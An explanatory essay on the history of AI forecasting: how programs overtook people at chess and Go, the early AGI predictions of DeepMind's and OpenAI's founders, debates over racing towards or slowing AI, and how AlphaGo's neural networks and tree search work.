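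Fritz's losing bishop move shows how a person could help. Programs of that time calculated almost perfectly as far as they searched but missed what lay beyond, so a partner who could recognise a bad long-term plan was useful. As programs searched further and evaluated positions better, they made fewer such mistakes. Eventually, people who overruled the program made its play worse more often than better. Even when two programs disagreed, a third program could choose between them instead of a person.

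No match settled when people stopped being able to improve a chess program's play, and accounts that place the change in the 2010s rest largely on the impressions of people who follow chess. If that date is right, there were perhaps ten years when a program could beat any person but a person could still improve the program's play. Someone who expects machines to overtake people at a job should probably expect a similar but temporary period when people can still improve the machines' work.

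People kept playing chess after machines overtook them. *Advancing the (Elite) Grandmasters* (Bilalic and Vaci, 2024), which analyses 2.8 million decisions by elite players, suggests that AI has arguably improved human play instead of supplanting it. AI Impacts also thinks Carlsen's record is probably higher than it would have been without programs to learn from. So human play improved, but much more slowly than machine play.

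### How long machines took to cross the human range

AI Impacts estimates that chess programs took about 49 years to go from beginner level to better than any human. It gives over 30 years for the same progress in Go (AI Impacts, 2020) and in checkers. In the video game StarCraft, programs took about 20 years to go from beginner to high professional level. Image recognition improved much faster. On ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, programs took only three years to go from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one.

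These figures are evidence against the idea that a machine will surpass experts almost as soon as it matches an ordinary person. In board games, the gap in skill between a beginner and a champion was wide, and machines took decades to cross it. A researcher who had watched this had a decent reason to expect the same elsewhere, and to think human-level AI was distant.

The shorter times for StarCraft and ImageNet aren't directly comparable with the others. AI Impacts timed StarCraft programs only to professional level, and the two levels on ImageNet are much closer together than a novice and a world champion. Five cases with three different definitions are too few to show that the crossing is getting faster. They do show that it can take anything from three years to fifty, so knowing that machines have reached beginner level in some domain is little help in predicting when they will finish.

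### Moravec's rising flood

Moravec's 1998 paper, which estimated the brain's computing power from the retina, ended with the best-known picture of machines overtaking people in one domain after another. He imagined human abilities as a landscape, with arithmetic and rote memorisation as lowlands, chess and theorem proving as foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction as high peaks. Computer performance was water slowly flooding it. Around 1950 the water began to cover the lowlands, and human calculators and record clerks lost their work. By 1998 it had reached the foothills. Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov, and in 1996 a program called EQP had proved an algebra conjecture that had eluded mathematicians for sixty years. Moravec expected the water to cover the peaks within another half century.

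The order in which machines overtake people comes from evolution. People are good at what has long mattered for survival, such as moving around and dealing with one another, and bad at recent inventions such as long division. A computer has no such history and, as a universal machine, can in principle do any of these tasks. Moravec concluded that machines would pass people first where people are weakest.

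The physicist Max Tegmark later drew the landscape and wrote a caption, which *AI*, a page on the website LifeArchitect.ai, reproduces. In Tegmark's version, height stands for how difficult a task is for computers, so the tasks machines master last are the highest by definition. Moravec's own version is riskier and more useful because it predicts that machines will master walking and conversation after theorem proving. It would be wrong if machines learned to talk well before they could prove difficult theorems, or mastered conversation long before they could handle objects as well as people do.

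Moravec also assumed that machines advance mainly through better hardware. He attributed the rise of computer chess to "a handful of good ideas" and especially to a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences a machine could explore. Later evidence suggests that better programs mattered more than he thought. The laptop that ran Fritz in 2005 examined 1.6 million positions a second, less than a hundredth of Deep Blue's figure, yet Fritz and its two teammates beat three former world champions. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* ran older and newer versions of the program Stockfish against each other with varying amounts of thinking time. It attributed 30 to 50 per cent of the recent progress in computer chess to computing power and the rest to better algorithms.

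If programs matter that much, machine ability has no single water level, because a good idea for chess may improve performance at chess and nowhere else. Moravec also noted that manufacturers who wanted publicity let chess programs run on supercomputers, which most AI researchers could not use. Machines may have overtaken people at chess when they did partly because IBM was willing to pay for it, so chess's place in the order is poor evidence about when an unglamorous ability would follow.

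### Did mastery of chess carry over to anything?

By the late 1990s, computers had overtaken people at enough games for observers to extrapolate from. Science News (1997) quoted an organiser who said that computers now had the edge in several of the games at his event, though ten years earlier none had been close to championship level in any of them. In January 2016 Silver and Hassabis (2016), who led the work on AlphaGo at DeepMind, opened *AlphaGo* with a longer list that ran from noughts and crosses in 1952 through checkers and chess to the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011 and Atari video games in 2014. Discover's *Artificial Intelligence Just Mastered Go, But One Game Still Gives AI Trouble* predicted that computers would not master ten-player poker for a while. Three years later a program beat professionals at six-player poker.

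But this list includes only successes, and nearly everything on it has fixed rules and a clear winner. Most human work has neither, so a manager, for example, cannot practice a meeting a million times and score each attempt as a win or a loss.

As Hsu (2020) explains in *AI and Play, Part 2*, Deep Blue's success showed that grandmaster chess required little intelligence given enough raw computing power. This disappointed the early hope that great chess would require humanlike thought. Soon after the match, Epstein, a computer scientist at Hunter College in New York, similarly argued that programs now played many board games at least as well as the best experts, but that human players also learn, plan and combine several kinds of knowledge.

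IBM lists other uses for Deep Blue's technology, including drug discovery and financial risk assessment. The method of running many processors in parallel carried over to these uses. Deep Blue's scoring of chess positions, which its builders had tuned with help from grandmasters, was useless for anything except chess. IBM later had a similar problem with Watson, which won at *Jeopardy!* in 2011. When IBM tried to apply Watson to medicine, it struggled with inconsistently written health records and could not compare a new patient with previous ones.

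The usual reply is that programs which learn might be different. When experts supply a program's knowledge, every new domain needs new experts and years of work, but a method that lets a program learn by practice might work elsewhere too. In 1992, Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program at IBM had learned largely by *self-play*, playing against copies of itself to improve. DeepMind's Atari work went further, because by 2014 one method had learned dozens of different games from the pixels on the screen.

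For most of the period, machine learning was an unreliable way to build a strong game program. Chinook's builders tried to tune its scoring automatically, with neural networks among other methods, but could not match the results of tuning it by hand, a job they disliked and hoped never to repeat. Even in DeepMind's Atari work, only the method carried over between games. DeepMind had to train a new network for each game, and expertise at one did not help in playing the next.

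In a 2019 lecture that Hsu cites, Hinton said he thought reinforcement learning was too inefficient to reach human-level intelligence, because a program can play games at enormous speed but people cannot speed up time. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had argued in 1990 that general intelligence would have to come from dealing with the physical world, which games simplify away.

I find the reply persuasive but limited. It removes the strongest reason for thinking that success at games brings human-level AI no closer, which was that each game took a new feat of engineering. But it gives no reason to think that a method that works on games will work on everything, and before 2016 nobody had shown a learning program beating the best people at anything as hard as chess.

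### Go before AlphaGo

Go was the obvious place to look for such a program, since the methods that worked for chess had not worked for Go. Two players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 points, and each tries to surround more territory. Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto (2014) recalled in *Go-bot, Go* that after Deep Blue, many people assumed computer scientists would eventually win at any game, but they were still stuck on Go.

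Go is difficult for computers partly because there are so many possible moves. A chess player has about 38 to choose from on average, by the estimate Hsu uses, while the first player in Go has 361. In chess, three moves by each side allow about 38^6, or 3 billion, sequences, which a machine with Deep Blue's speed could examine in 15 seconds. At the start of a Go game, three moves by each side allow 361 × 360 × 359 × 358 × 357 × 356, or about 2 million billion, sequences, which would take the same machine about four months.

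That comparison overstates how hard Go was for computers. Programs do not examine every sequence, because they can discard a line of play once it proves worse than an alternative. The number of positions also grows exponentially with depth in both games, so even with 361 choices at every turn, a program examining the same number of positions can search about 60 per cent as far ahead in Go as in chess, which is a serious but not insurmountable disadvantage.

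The greater problem was how to score a position when the search stopped. A chess program can get a rough idea of who is winning by counting the pieces. In Go all the stones are alike, and whether a group survives may depend on stones across the board. Strong players can see this, but nobody had turned their judgment into a rule that a program could apply quickly. Without a reliable way to score positions, a program gains little from examining more of them and can't identify which lines to discard.

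From about 2006, programmers got around this by using randomness. In *Monte Carlo tree search*, the program plays out a position to the end many times with largely random moves and counts how often each side wins. It then spends more time on the moves that have done best so far. This takes almost no knowledge of Go beyond the rules, which are enough to determine who has won a finished game. In August 2009 Fuego, a program of this kind developed by Schaeffer's colleagues at Alberta, beat the top professional Chou Chun-hsun in a game on a small 9-by-9 board.

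On the full board, Go programs still needed a handicap against professionals in 2014. A weaker player can start with extra stones, and that March the program Crazy Stone beat the Japanese professional Norimoto Yoda by two and a half points with a four-stone handicap, according to a report that the American Go Association carried. Wikipedia's *Computer Go* records that the program lost a match without a handicap that year to a strong German amateur, Franz-Jozef Dickhut, after winning the first game by a point and a half. Google's January 2016 announcement of its own program, *AlphaGo*, still described other Go programs as no better than amateurs.

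The best-known forecast of when a computer would beat the best people at Go dates from the summer of 1997, the year of Deep Blue's victory. Smithsonian Magazine quotes Piet Hut, an astrophysicist and Go enthusiast, who told The New York Times that it might take a hundred years, "maybe even longer". His reason was that a reasonably intelligent person could learn the game and beat every existing program within a few months. That was a fair description of the programs at the time, but it didn't show how fast they would improve.

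Rémi Coulom, who wrote the Go program Crazy Stone, told Wired in 2014 that a program might win without a handicap in about ten years, though he added that he did not like to make predictions. Others were more pessimistic. According to Engelking, in *Go, Go AlphaGo*, AI experts had thought even 2030 would be a stretch.

AlphaGo, which combined Monte Carlo tree search with neural networks, beat Lee Sedol in March 2016, 19 years after Hut's forecast and less than two years after Coulom's. Herbert Simon had made the opposite mistake about chess, predicting that a computer would take the championship within ten years when it took forty. All three were forecasting progress in a single game with fixed rules, where everyone could see how well the current programs played, and each was wrong about how long it would take by a factor of four or more.

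## What the founding records of DeepMind and OpenAI show

AlphaGo can't have persuaded DeepMind's founders that human-level AI was coming, because they believed it years before they built AlphaGo. A thesis, blog posts, a lecture report and private emails record what the founders of DeepMind and OpenAI thought at the time. Later interviews fill some gaps but are less reliable, because people tend to remember their predictions as neater than they were.

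### Shane Legg's forecast

Legg made his forecast about ten years before he helped to found DeepMind. He told TIME that he was working as a software engineer at the time and had just read Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He took the forecast seriously enough to go back to university in 2003 for a doctorate in AI. TIME gives the year he predicted as 2028, but in his December 2009 blog post *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, Legg wrote that for the previous ten years he had predicted roughly human-level AGI in 2025.

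His thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (Legg, 2008), was much more cautious. He argued only that the possibility of such machines "cannot be completely discounted", and declined to claim that they would arrive or to say when. He described the subject as almost taboo among researchers, most of whom were very sceptical about seeing truly intelligent machines in their lifetimes. By then he had spent nearly a decade privately expecting human-level AI in about 2025. In a comment under the 2009 post, he wrote that most AGI researchers he knew left AGI out of their papers, for fear that colleagues would label them cranks. If so, published papers from those years are a poor guide to what AGI researchers believed.

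Most of the thesis is about AIXI, a theoretical agent that Legg's supervisor, Marcus Hutter, had defined. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its experience, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Hutter proved that it eventually behaves optimally wherever a general agent can. AIXI is a mathematical definition of a superintelligent agent, but it needs infinite computing power, so nobody can build it, and the definition does little to show that engineers could build any superintelligent agent.

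Legg used the same theory to define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. His measure for an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over all computable environments μ. V is the total reward that the agent can expect in an environment, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment. An environment that takes ten more bits to describe therefore counts about a thousandth as much. Nobody can calculate this sum exactly, because no program can work out K for every environment. But a researcher can estimate it by testing an agent on many different tasks, and a shelf of video games is a convenient supply of them.

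Legg explained the 2025 date in the blog post. He plotted the speed of the fastest supercomputers over 50 years and predicted that they would reach about 10^18 operations a second by 2020. He concluded that computing power was no longer likely to be the obstacle, so the main question was whether anyone could find the right algorithms. Neuroscience encouraged him, because brains seemed to use a form of reinforcement learning that researchers already understood fairly well. He thought the hard part was the cortex, the brain's outer layer. He doubted that neuroscientists would explain it soon, but guessed that within ten years machine learning would produce something that could do the same job.

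That guess about the cortex is the weakest part of the forecast. Legg could extrapolate the speed of supercomputers from a graph, but he had nothing similar for progress in algorithms. John McCarthy had refused to give a date for this reason.

Legg also gave 2025 as the single most likely year and 2028 as the mean, and he was 90 per cent confident that the date would fall between 2018 and 2036. A commenter, Carl Shulman, objected that equally clever and well-informed people disagreed, such as Josh Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT. He said Legg needed to explain why they were wrong before he could be 90 per cent sure of such a narrow window. Legg answered that very few people followed both neuroscience and the growth of computing power, and that those he had asked gave roughly similar estimates. He admitted that this was quite likely a biased sample. Shulman had the stronger argument,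 because people who choose to study how the brain might help to build AGI probably already think it can be built soon.

The 50 per cent figure comes from an interview in 2011, in which Legg put the chance of human-level machine intelligence at 10 per cent by 2018, 50 per cent by 2028 and 90 per cent by 2050. These answers are less consistent with his earlier ones than they look. He described his forecast as a log-normal distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail of late dates. For any such curve,

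median = mode^(1/3) × mean^(2/3)

Counting from the start of 2010, his mode was 15 years away and his mean 18, so the median was about 17 years away, in 2027. The same curve reaches 90 per cent in about 2036, fourteen years earlier than the date he gave in the interview. People who quote only "50 per cent by 2028" miss this difference. His central estimate had barely moved, but either he thought a longer wait was much more likely in 2011, or he had not worked out what his curve implied.

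The interviewer had asked Legg to assume that no global catastrophe would halt progress, and Legg attached a similar condition to his own forecasts. So his figures, like those in later surveys, are estimates of when human-level AI will arrive if research continues.

He still gives a 50 per cent chance by 2028, but now for what he calls "minimal AGI", an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. The Decoder reports that he expects full AGI, which would also cover exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories, three to six years after that. In 2009, "roughly human level" could have meant either minimal or full AGI.

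### The Halloween scenario

On 31 October 2009 Legg, then a researcher at University College London, gave a public lecture at Birkbeck College in London. He met Demis Hassabis at University College London that year. The lecture's programme, given in The Lecture List's *Machine super intelligence*, ended with the question of whether building a superintelligent machine was a good idea.

About 50 people came, and one of them, Wood (2009), wrote up the last slide in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020’s*. In Wood's account, Legg assumed that by the early 2020s desktop computers would perform 10^15 operations a second, researchers would have powerful learning algorithms based on "deep belief networks", a kind of neural network, and neuroscientists would understand reinforcement learning in the brain fairly well. Many groups would then be working on brain-like AGI. Some would get promising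 results and gain access to supercomputers a thousand times faster than a desktop, where an almost human-level program might suddenly become superintelligent.

Legg expected that nobody would have a practical theory of how to make such a machine safe by then. Wood considered two responses. One was to move researchers from AGI to safety, which he thought very hard because research went on independently in many parts of the world. The other was to look for reasons to think AGI would take longer, which he called reckless. He did not consider asking governments to slow the research.

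A year later Legg co-founded a company to build AGI. In the 2011 interview he called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", and put the chance of human extinction within about a year of human-level AI at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%". He also thought it was hard to make a machine safe before anyone knew how it would work, which is one reason a person with these fears might want to build one.

### How DeepMind began

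Hassabis announced his goal in August 2010 at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco, a conference on the prospect of superhuman machines. Hodson, in *DeepMind and Google*, describes him hesitating on stage before he said "AGI". Hassabis argued that written rules for thought could never capture the brain's subtlety, and that researchers who copied the brain's wiring were studying the wrong level, like someone who takes a computer apart to find out how Excel works. He wanted to borrow the brain's general methods instead, such as replaying experiences during sleep to learn from them. DeepMind made its first public appearance in that talk, as a logo on his first slide.

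Hassabis's real reason for attending the conference was to get a minute with Peter Thiel, the investor who funded it. Thiel had said at the previous year's summit that his greatest fear about superhuman machines was that they would take too long to arrive. He invested £1.4 million of the £2 million DeepMind raised. Hassabis officially founded the company on 15 November 2010 with Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, a childhood friend.

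DeepMind's business plan was to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. In a conversation at Stanford, Hassabis said that solving intelligence meant building AGI, and that the investors who heard the plan in 2010 were "quite confused" (McDowell, 2026). Hassabis told Fortune that he wanted DeepMind to be the first company to build AGI.

Hassabis has also recalled that he and Legg extrapolated computing power and algorithms and expected the work to take about 20 years, which would mean 2030. This is a fair recollection, though slightly longer than the 15 to 18 years Legg estimated in his posts from the time. DeepMind's founders therefore expected human-level AI much sooner than Hinton did when he said 2070. In December 2019, after nine years of work, Hassabis did not think it was close. He wrote in DeepMind (2019) that there was "a long way left to go", both for the company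 and for the field.

DeepMind trained its programs on games for practical reasons. A game is self-contained and has a clear score, which reinforcement learning needs, and a program can play it any number of times without hurting anyone. Games are also designed to challenge people rather than to suit a researcher's favourite method. Hassabis said in an interview with Martin Ford that games were "just our training domain" for general algorithms. Games can also run faster than real time, a feature that later made Hinton doubt reinforcement learning.

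Legg's test was more demanding than winning. When asked in 2011 for a milestone that would put human-level AI within five years, he suggested a machine that could learn a very wide range of games from the screen images and transfer its understanding from one game to another. DeepMind's Atari program later learned games this way but did not transfer its understanding between them.

Hassabis told the Stanford audience that DeepMind started with *Pong*, a simple bat-and-ball game, and gave the program only the roughly 20,000 pixels on the screen. The program lost every game 21–0 for what felt like six months, though he thinks it may have been two. With money running out, he wondered whether they were ten or twenty years too early. Then the program won a point, and soon it was winning whole games. The founders' confidence had limits, since a few months of bad results were enough to make Hassabis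 consider adding a decade or two to his estimate.

Hassabis had wanted to build a program that could beat the best human Go player since his student days. Hodson reports that Hassabis described the plan to a Japanese board-game master in the summer of 1997, a few months after Deep Blue beat Kasparov. So the belief at DeepMind that machines could reach human level came before AlphaGo and helped to produce it.

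A contract is better evidence of belief than a mission statement, which may only be there to attract investors and staff. An anonymous source told Hodson that in the year before Google bought DeepMind for $600 million in January 2014, the two companies signed an agreement giving an ethics board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever DeepMind might create it. DeepMind would not answer detailed questions about this. If the source is right, senior lawyers were drawing up terms for a technology that did not exist, two years before the public heard of AlphaGo.

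### The emails that led to OpenAI

Most of OpenAI's early emails are public because Elon Musk, one of its founders, sued it in 2024. Some emerged in court, and OpenAI published others in its defence in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (2024). Both sides had reasons to be selective about which emails they released, and redactions hide several passages. Still, the emails are better evidence of the founders' views than interviews are, because the founders were writing to each other and not to the public.

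On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that "almost definitely not" was his answer to whether anyone could stop people from building AI. He thought that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" that would give the technology to the world through some kind of non-profit. Musk replied that this was probably worth a conversation.

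Altman claimed that nobody could stop AI, the strongest of the three meanings of "inevitable", but gave no argument for this and no date. A month later he proposed that the project aim to create the first general AI, with safety as "a first-class requirement". Five people, including himself, Musk and Bill Gates, would decide how to use the technology when it was not obvious how to use it for the good of the world.

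Google worried OpenAI's founders because it owned DeepMind. Musk had invested in DeepMind and tried to buy it in early 2014, but Hassabis sold it to Google. Musk has said OpenAI exists because Google co-founder Larry Page did not take AI safety seriously enough in their late-night arguments.

OpenAI launched on 11 December 2015 with a statement, *Introducing OpenAI*, in which it described the AI of the day as impressive but narrow. It acknowledged that early researchers had been wrong to hope that solving chess would reveal how to build human-level intelligence, and wrote that this history made it "hard to predict when human-level AI might come within reach". The next sentence began "When it does", so OpenAI's public position was that human-level AI was coming at an unknown date. This is closer to McCarthy's view than to "inevitable but distant".

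This was shortly before the public knew about AlphaGo. Google DeepMind dates AlphaGo's unveiling to 2015, but the program played its first match against a professional in private that October, and Google announced the result in January 2016. Musk had contacts at DeepMind and could have heard about the work. But Altman's email came five months before the match, so AlphaGo's success can't explain his opinion.

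### How far apart the insiders' dates were

| Date | Source | When they expected human-level AI | Before AlphaGo's announcement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2009 | Legg | Most likely 2025, mean 2028 | Yes |
| 2011 | Legg | 10% by 2018, 50% by 2028, 90% by 2050 | Yes |
| December 2015 | OpenAI's launch statement | Hard to predict | Yes |
| February 2016 | Musk | DeepMind's chance likely above 10% by 2018–19 | No |
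| February 2016 | Ilya Sutskever | No date, because key ideas were missing | No |
| July 2017 | Sutskever | A chance from 2021 if someone had the algorithm, which he expected by 2023–25 | No |

About three weeks after the AlphaGo announcement, Musk told Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, that the chance of DeepMind "creating a deep mind" rose every year. He thought it would likely pass 10 per cent in two or three years, though it might not pass 50. Legg had also given a 10 per cent chance by 2018, but Musk was talking about a single company and left room for a figure several times higher.

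Musk was also surprised that researchers were taking so long to work out how machines could form concepts, which did not sound "super hard" to him. Sutskever replied the same day that solving concepts would not be enough, because machines would also have to learn without labelled examples, transfer what they learned between tasks and keep learning throughout their lives, and they were still doing badly with language. "We can't build AI today because we lack key ideas," he wrote. He added that computers might also be too slow, but nobody could tell, and that large clusters of computers were worth having but mattered less than talented people.

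By July 2017 Sutskever had reversed the emphasis, writing that neural networks had been the right approach all along and had only needed modern hardware. He added that slow computers might explain every past failure. He argued that breakthroughs had consistently come from models that took seven to ten days to train, because researchers lose track of what they are testing in longer experiments and use a bigger model when training takes less time. Faster hardware therefore lets them discover more in that week or so.

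He expected hardware for deep learning to become ten times faster each year for four or five years, or 10,000 to 100,000 times faster in all. (OpenAI later estimated that training computation doubled every 3.4 months, which is about elevenfold a year, but that growth came from using more chips as well as better ones.) He thought that after as little as four years, an overnight experiment would use so much computation that there was "an actual chance of waking up to AGI, given the right algorithm", and that two to four more years of experiments would be enough to find the algorithm.

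Quoting Sutskever's four-year forecast without its condition makes him sound more confident than he was. But the condition is also the weakest part of the forecast. He still listed several missing ideas, including how a machine could use its understanding of one thing to learn another and how it could look for deep causes as a scientist does. He expected these ideas within a few years because researchers with enough hardware had found the right algorithms before. As with Legg's guess about the cortex, he could extrapolate the progress of hardware but had to trust that the ideas would follow.

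In the same email, he also asked for money to increase OpenAI's graphics processors from 600 to 5,000, and suggested that it could ultimately build AGI with less than $10 billion of hardware. His short-term predictions show how optimistic he was that summer. He wrote that by the end of August OpenAI would completely solve adversarial examples, which are slightly altered images that fool a neural network, but nobody did.

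Sutskever mentioned AlphaGo only to say that DeepMind had rented 5,000 processors for it, and did not give it as a reason for changing his mind. DeepMind's progress affected Musk more. On 22 February 2016, before AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol, he wrote that DeepMind was "causing me extreme mental stress" and told OpenAI to pay whatever it took to recruit the best people. He already believed AGI was coming, so AlphaGo probably made him more worried about who would build it.

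Even the people making these forecasts did not always act as if they believed them. In September 2017, while the founders were negotiating control of a for-profit version of OpenAI, Sutskever and Greg Brockman told Musk and Altman that they had "not been seriously considering the implications of success", because doing so had seemed hubristic.

### The argument for building it first

Altman's email gives the start of an argument. Written out in full, it goes something like this:

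1. Nobody can stop people from developing AGI.
2. Whoever develops it first will have a great deal of influence over what happens next.
3. We would use that influence better than the people who are otherwise most likely to be first.
4. We have a reasonable chance of getting there first, or of changing how others behave.
5. By joining in, we would not do more harm than good, for instance by making everyone hurry.
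6. So we should try to build it.

Altman stated the first premise and implied the third. The argument depends heavily on the fifth, which the first doesn't support. Even if someone will certainly build AGI eventually, a new competitor can still affect whether that happens in 2030 or 2050, and how careful the builders are. People who find the argument persuasive may be confusing "it will happen anyway" with "it will happen at the same time and in the same way whatever we do".

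The third premise is a problem because every group can believe it about itself. Musk tried to buy DeepMind, then co-founded OpenAI to compete with it, and in 2023 started xAI to compete with OpenAI. The three companies can't all have been the safest choice. OpenAI's founders had doubts about one another within two years. In the same September 2017 email, Sutskever and Brockman agreed with Musk that Hassabis might create an "AGI dictatorship", then objected that the company structure under discussion would let Musk create one.

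Critics say the argument helps bring about what it predicts. People who think AGI is unstoppable build it, and their competitors point to them as proof that nobody can stop it. The emails give this some support. On the day of OpenAI's launch, Altman told Musk that DeepMind planned large counteroffers to the new staff and proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. In February 2016 Musk wanted the company to have "a high sense of urgency". By July 2017 Sutskever wanted "an overwhelming hardware advantage".

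Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 book *The Infinity Machine* draws on more than thirty hours of conversation with Hassabis, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. *Book review*, a response to the book on LessWrong, recounts that Hassabis imagined gathering the best scientists into one secluded project so that nobody would need to race. Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman attended a DeepMind safety meeting, heard the company's plans and then backed a rival. In Mallaby's telling, that ended the hope of a single project.

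It is harder to show that AI would have developed much more slowly without OpenAI. Its founders probably sped up development, but they did not start the competition. Large companies were bidding for researchers before 2015. Facebook had offered more than Google for DeepMind, and Google already had a second AI laboratory. A single project would also have left one company with nobody to check it, which Musk feared.

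A second criticism is that the belief suits the people who hold it. If AGI is inevitable, building it is not reckless, and the builder gets fascinating work and possibly enormous power. Money alone doesn't explain the founders' choices very well, since some early recruits took large pay cuts, and one candidate was earning $800,000 a year at Facebook when OpenAI was offering a salary of $175,000 and a bonus. Power is a more plausible motive, given how hard the founders fought over control in 2017. Other people should therefore give little weight to the founders' confidence in the belief and ask for evidence, though none of this shows that the belief is false.

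### Technologies that people have held back

Katja Grace of AI Impacts collected some evidence against the belief in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). She listed technologies that people have slowed or abandoned despite their value, including nuclear power, geoengineering and several kinds of genetic research.

One of Grace's cases is recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genes from different organisms. In 1974 leading biologists called for a voluntary halt to some experiments while they worked out which were dangerous, and the following year, at a conference at Asilomar in California, they agreed on rules for resuming. The usual reply is that the pause was short, since the US government relaxed its guidelines within a few years and scientists had made human insulin in bacteria by 1978. That is a good reply to anyone who thinks Asilomar shows that people can prevent a technology,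 but Grace's title is about slowing down, which the biologists did.

Her other case lasted longer. Almost no one clones people or alters the genes of human embryos that will become children, although a country that did so might gain an advantage over others. Governments did not need a worldwide treaty to achieve this. After the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of twin girls, a Chinese court sent him to prison.

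AI is harder to hold back than human cloning. Most people find cloning repugnant, and any advantage to a country would take a generation to arrive. A better AI system can earn money within months, and each improvement on the way to AGI is useful in itself, so there is no obvious place to stop. He Jiankui's experiment also shows that a ban can fail once, and with AGI one failure might be enough. These differences don't make it impossible to stop AI, though, and they are not enough to support Altman's "almost definitely not."

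In his book, Mallaby leans towards thinking that a race was inevitable. His reviewer is unconvinced, because countries more hostile to each other than the United States and China are now have agreed to limit nuclear weapons. Software is harder for inspectors to find than uranium or reactors because it is easy to copy and hide, but the founders' own estimates suggest that AGI would not be so easy to hide. If it takes billions of dollars of specialised hardware and some of the best researchers in the world, only a few organisations can attempt it, and governments can find out who they are. If hardware gets cheaper and algorithms improve, more groups could manage it, and governments would find it harder to track them.

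By 2026 many insiders were asking for AI to slow down. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown, and Altman, Hassabis and Musk backed him. In November Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed outside testing, government power to block risky training and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. He opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the companies would shape the rules to suit themselves.

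Altman could consistently believe both that nobody can stop AI and that governments can slow it. Asking for a slowdown is different from achieving one, and a delay of two or three months would not contradict the claim that AGI is inevitable. Altman did promise in 2015 to support regulation. But when he concluded that humanity could not be stopped from developing AI, he next considered who should get there first, and did not ask whether everyone could take longer.

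## The AlphaGo experiments: how the programs worked and what they achieved

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how DeepMind built AlphaGo. The program kept the kind of tree search that earlier Go programs used and added two neural networks to guide it. The *policy network* narrows the search to promising moves at each turn. The *value network* estimates who is winning, so the search can stop before the end of the game.

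### Training the two networks

The policy network takes a position and gives every legal move a probability. DeepMind trained it on nearly 30 million positions from 160,000 games between strong players on an internet server, adjusting its weights to raise the probability of the moves those players chose. On positions it had not trained on, its most probable move matched the player's move in 57 per cent of cases, compared with a previous best of 44 per cent.

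The network had been trained to imitate people rather than to win, so DeepMind made a copy and improved it by self-play. The copy played about 1.3 million games against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. Training made its moves more probable after a win and less probable after a loss. After a day, the copy won more than 80 per cent of its games against the original. It also won 85 per cent against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program, which ran 100,000 simulations per move while the network did not look ahead at all.

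The value network rates a position with a number from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. DeepMind first tried to train it on complete human games. But successive positions in a game differ by only one stone and share the same result, so the network memorised how particular games had ended. Its average squared error was 0.19 on the games it had trained on and 0.37 on new ones. DeepMind then had the first AlphaGo, which had begun by learning from human examples, play 30 million games against itself, and trained the value network on one position from each. The two errors were then almost equal, at 0.226 and 0.234.

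### How the search picks a move

AlphaGo chooses a move by running many simulations from the current position. In each simulation it moves down a tree of possible continuations, and at every position s it follows the move a with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + u(s, a), where u(s, a) = c · P(s, a) · √(Σ N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a))

- P(s, a) is the probability that the policy network gives to the move.
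- N(s, a) is the number of simulations that have already tried it.
- Σ N(s, b) is the number of simulations that have tried any move b from that position.
- Q(s, a) is the average result of the simulations that tried the move, between −1 and +1.
- c is a constant that sets how much the program explores. DeepMind used 5 against Fan Hui, its first professional opponent.

Q is high for moves that have done well so far. The bonus u starts high for moves that the policy network rates as probable and shrinks each time the search tries them.

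Suppose there are only two legal moves, A and B, and the program has run 100 simulations, so the square root of the count is 10. The policy network gives A a much higher probability, but B has had better results.

| Move | P | N | Q | u | Q + u |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 80 | 0.10 | 5 × 0.8 × 10 / 81 = 0.49 | 0.59 |
| B | 0.2 | 20 | 0.30 | 5 × 0.2 × 10 / 21 = 0.48 | 0.78 |

The next simulation tries B. If B's average stays at 0.30, the program will try B twelve times in a row before B's bonus has shrunk enough for it to try A again. If B's average had been 0.10, the same as A's, the program would have tried A instead, because A's score would have been 0.59 and B's 0.58.

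When a simulation reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, AlphaGo scores it in two ways. The value network estimates the outcome, and a small, fast program plays the game out to the end, which gives +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. This program matches human moves only 24 per cent of the time, but it chooses a move in two millionths of a second, while the policy network takes three thousandths. AlphaGo averages the two scores. If the value network rates a position at 0.4 and the played-out game is lost, the position scores (0.4 − 1) / 2 = −0.3. AlphaGo then includes this score in the running average Q of every move that led to the position. When time runs out, it plays the move it has tried most often.

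The search took P from the network that imitated people, although the self-play version was the stronger player. The imitating network worked better in the search, presumably because people consider a variety of promising moves, while the stronger network concentrated on a single best one.

Silver and colleagues also measured each part's contribution by removing parts and having the resulting programs play one another. On a single machine, the full program had an Elo rating of 2890. Without the value network it fell to 2416, and without the fast playouts to 2177. The policy network on its own, with no search, rated 1517, well below the 1929 of Crazy Stone, the best earlier program in the test. Search therefore added nearly 1,400 points. AlphaGo still examined thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had against Kasparov, because it used its networks to choose which positions to examine.

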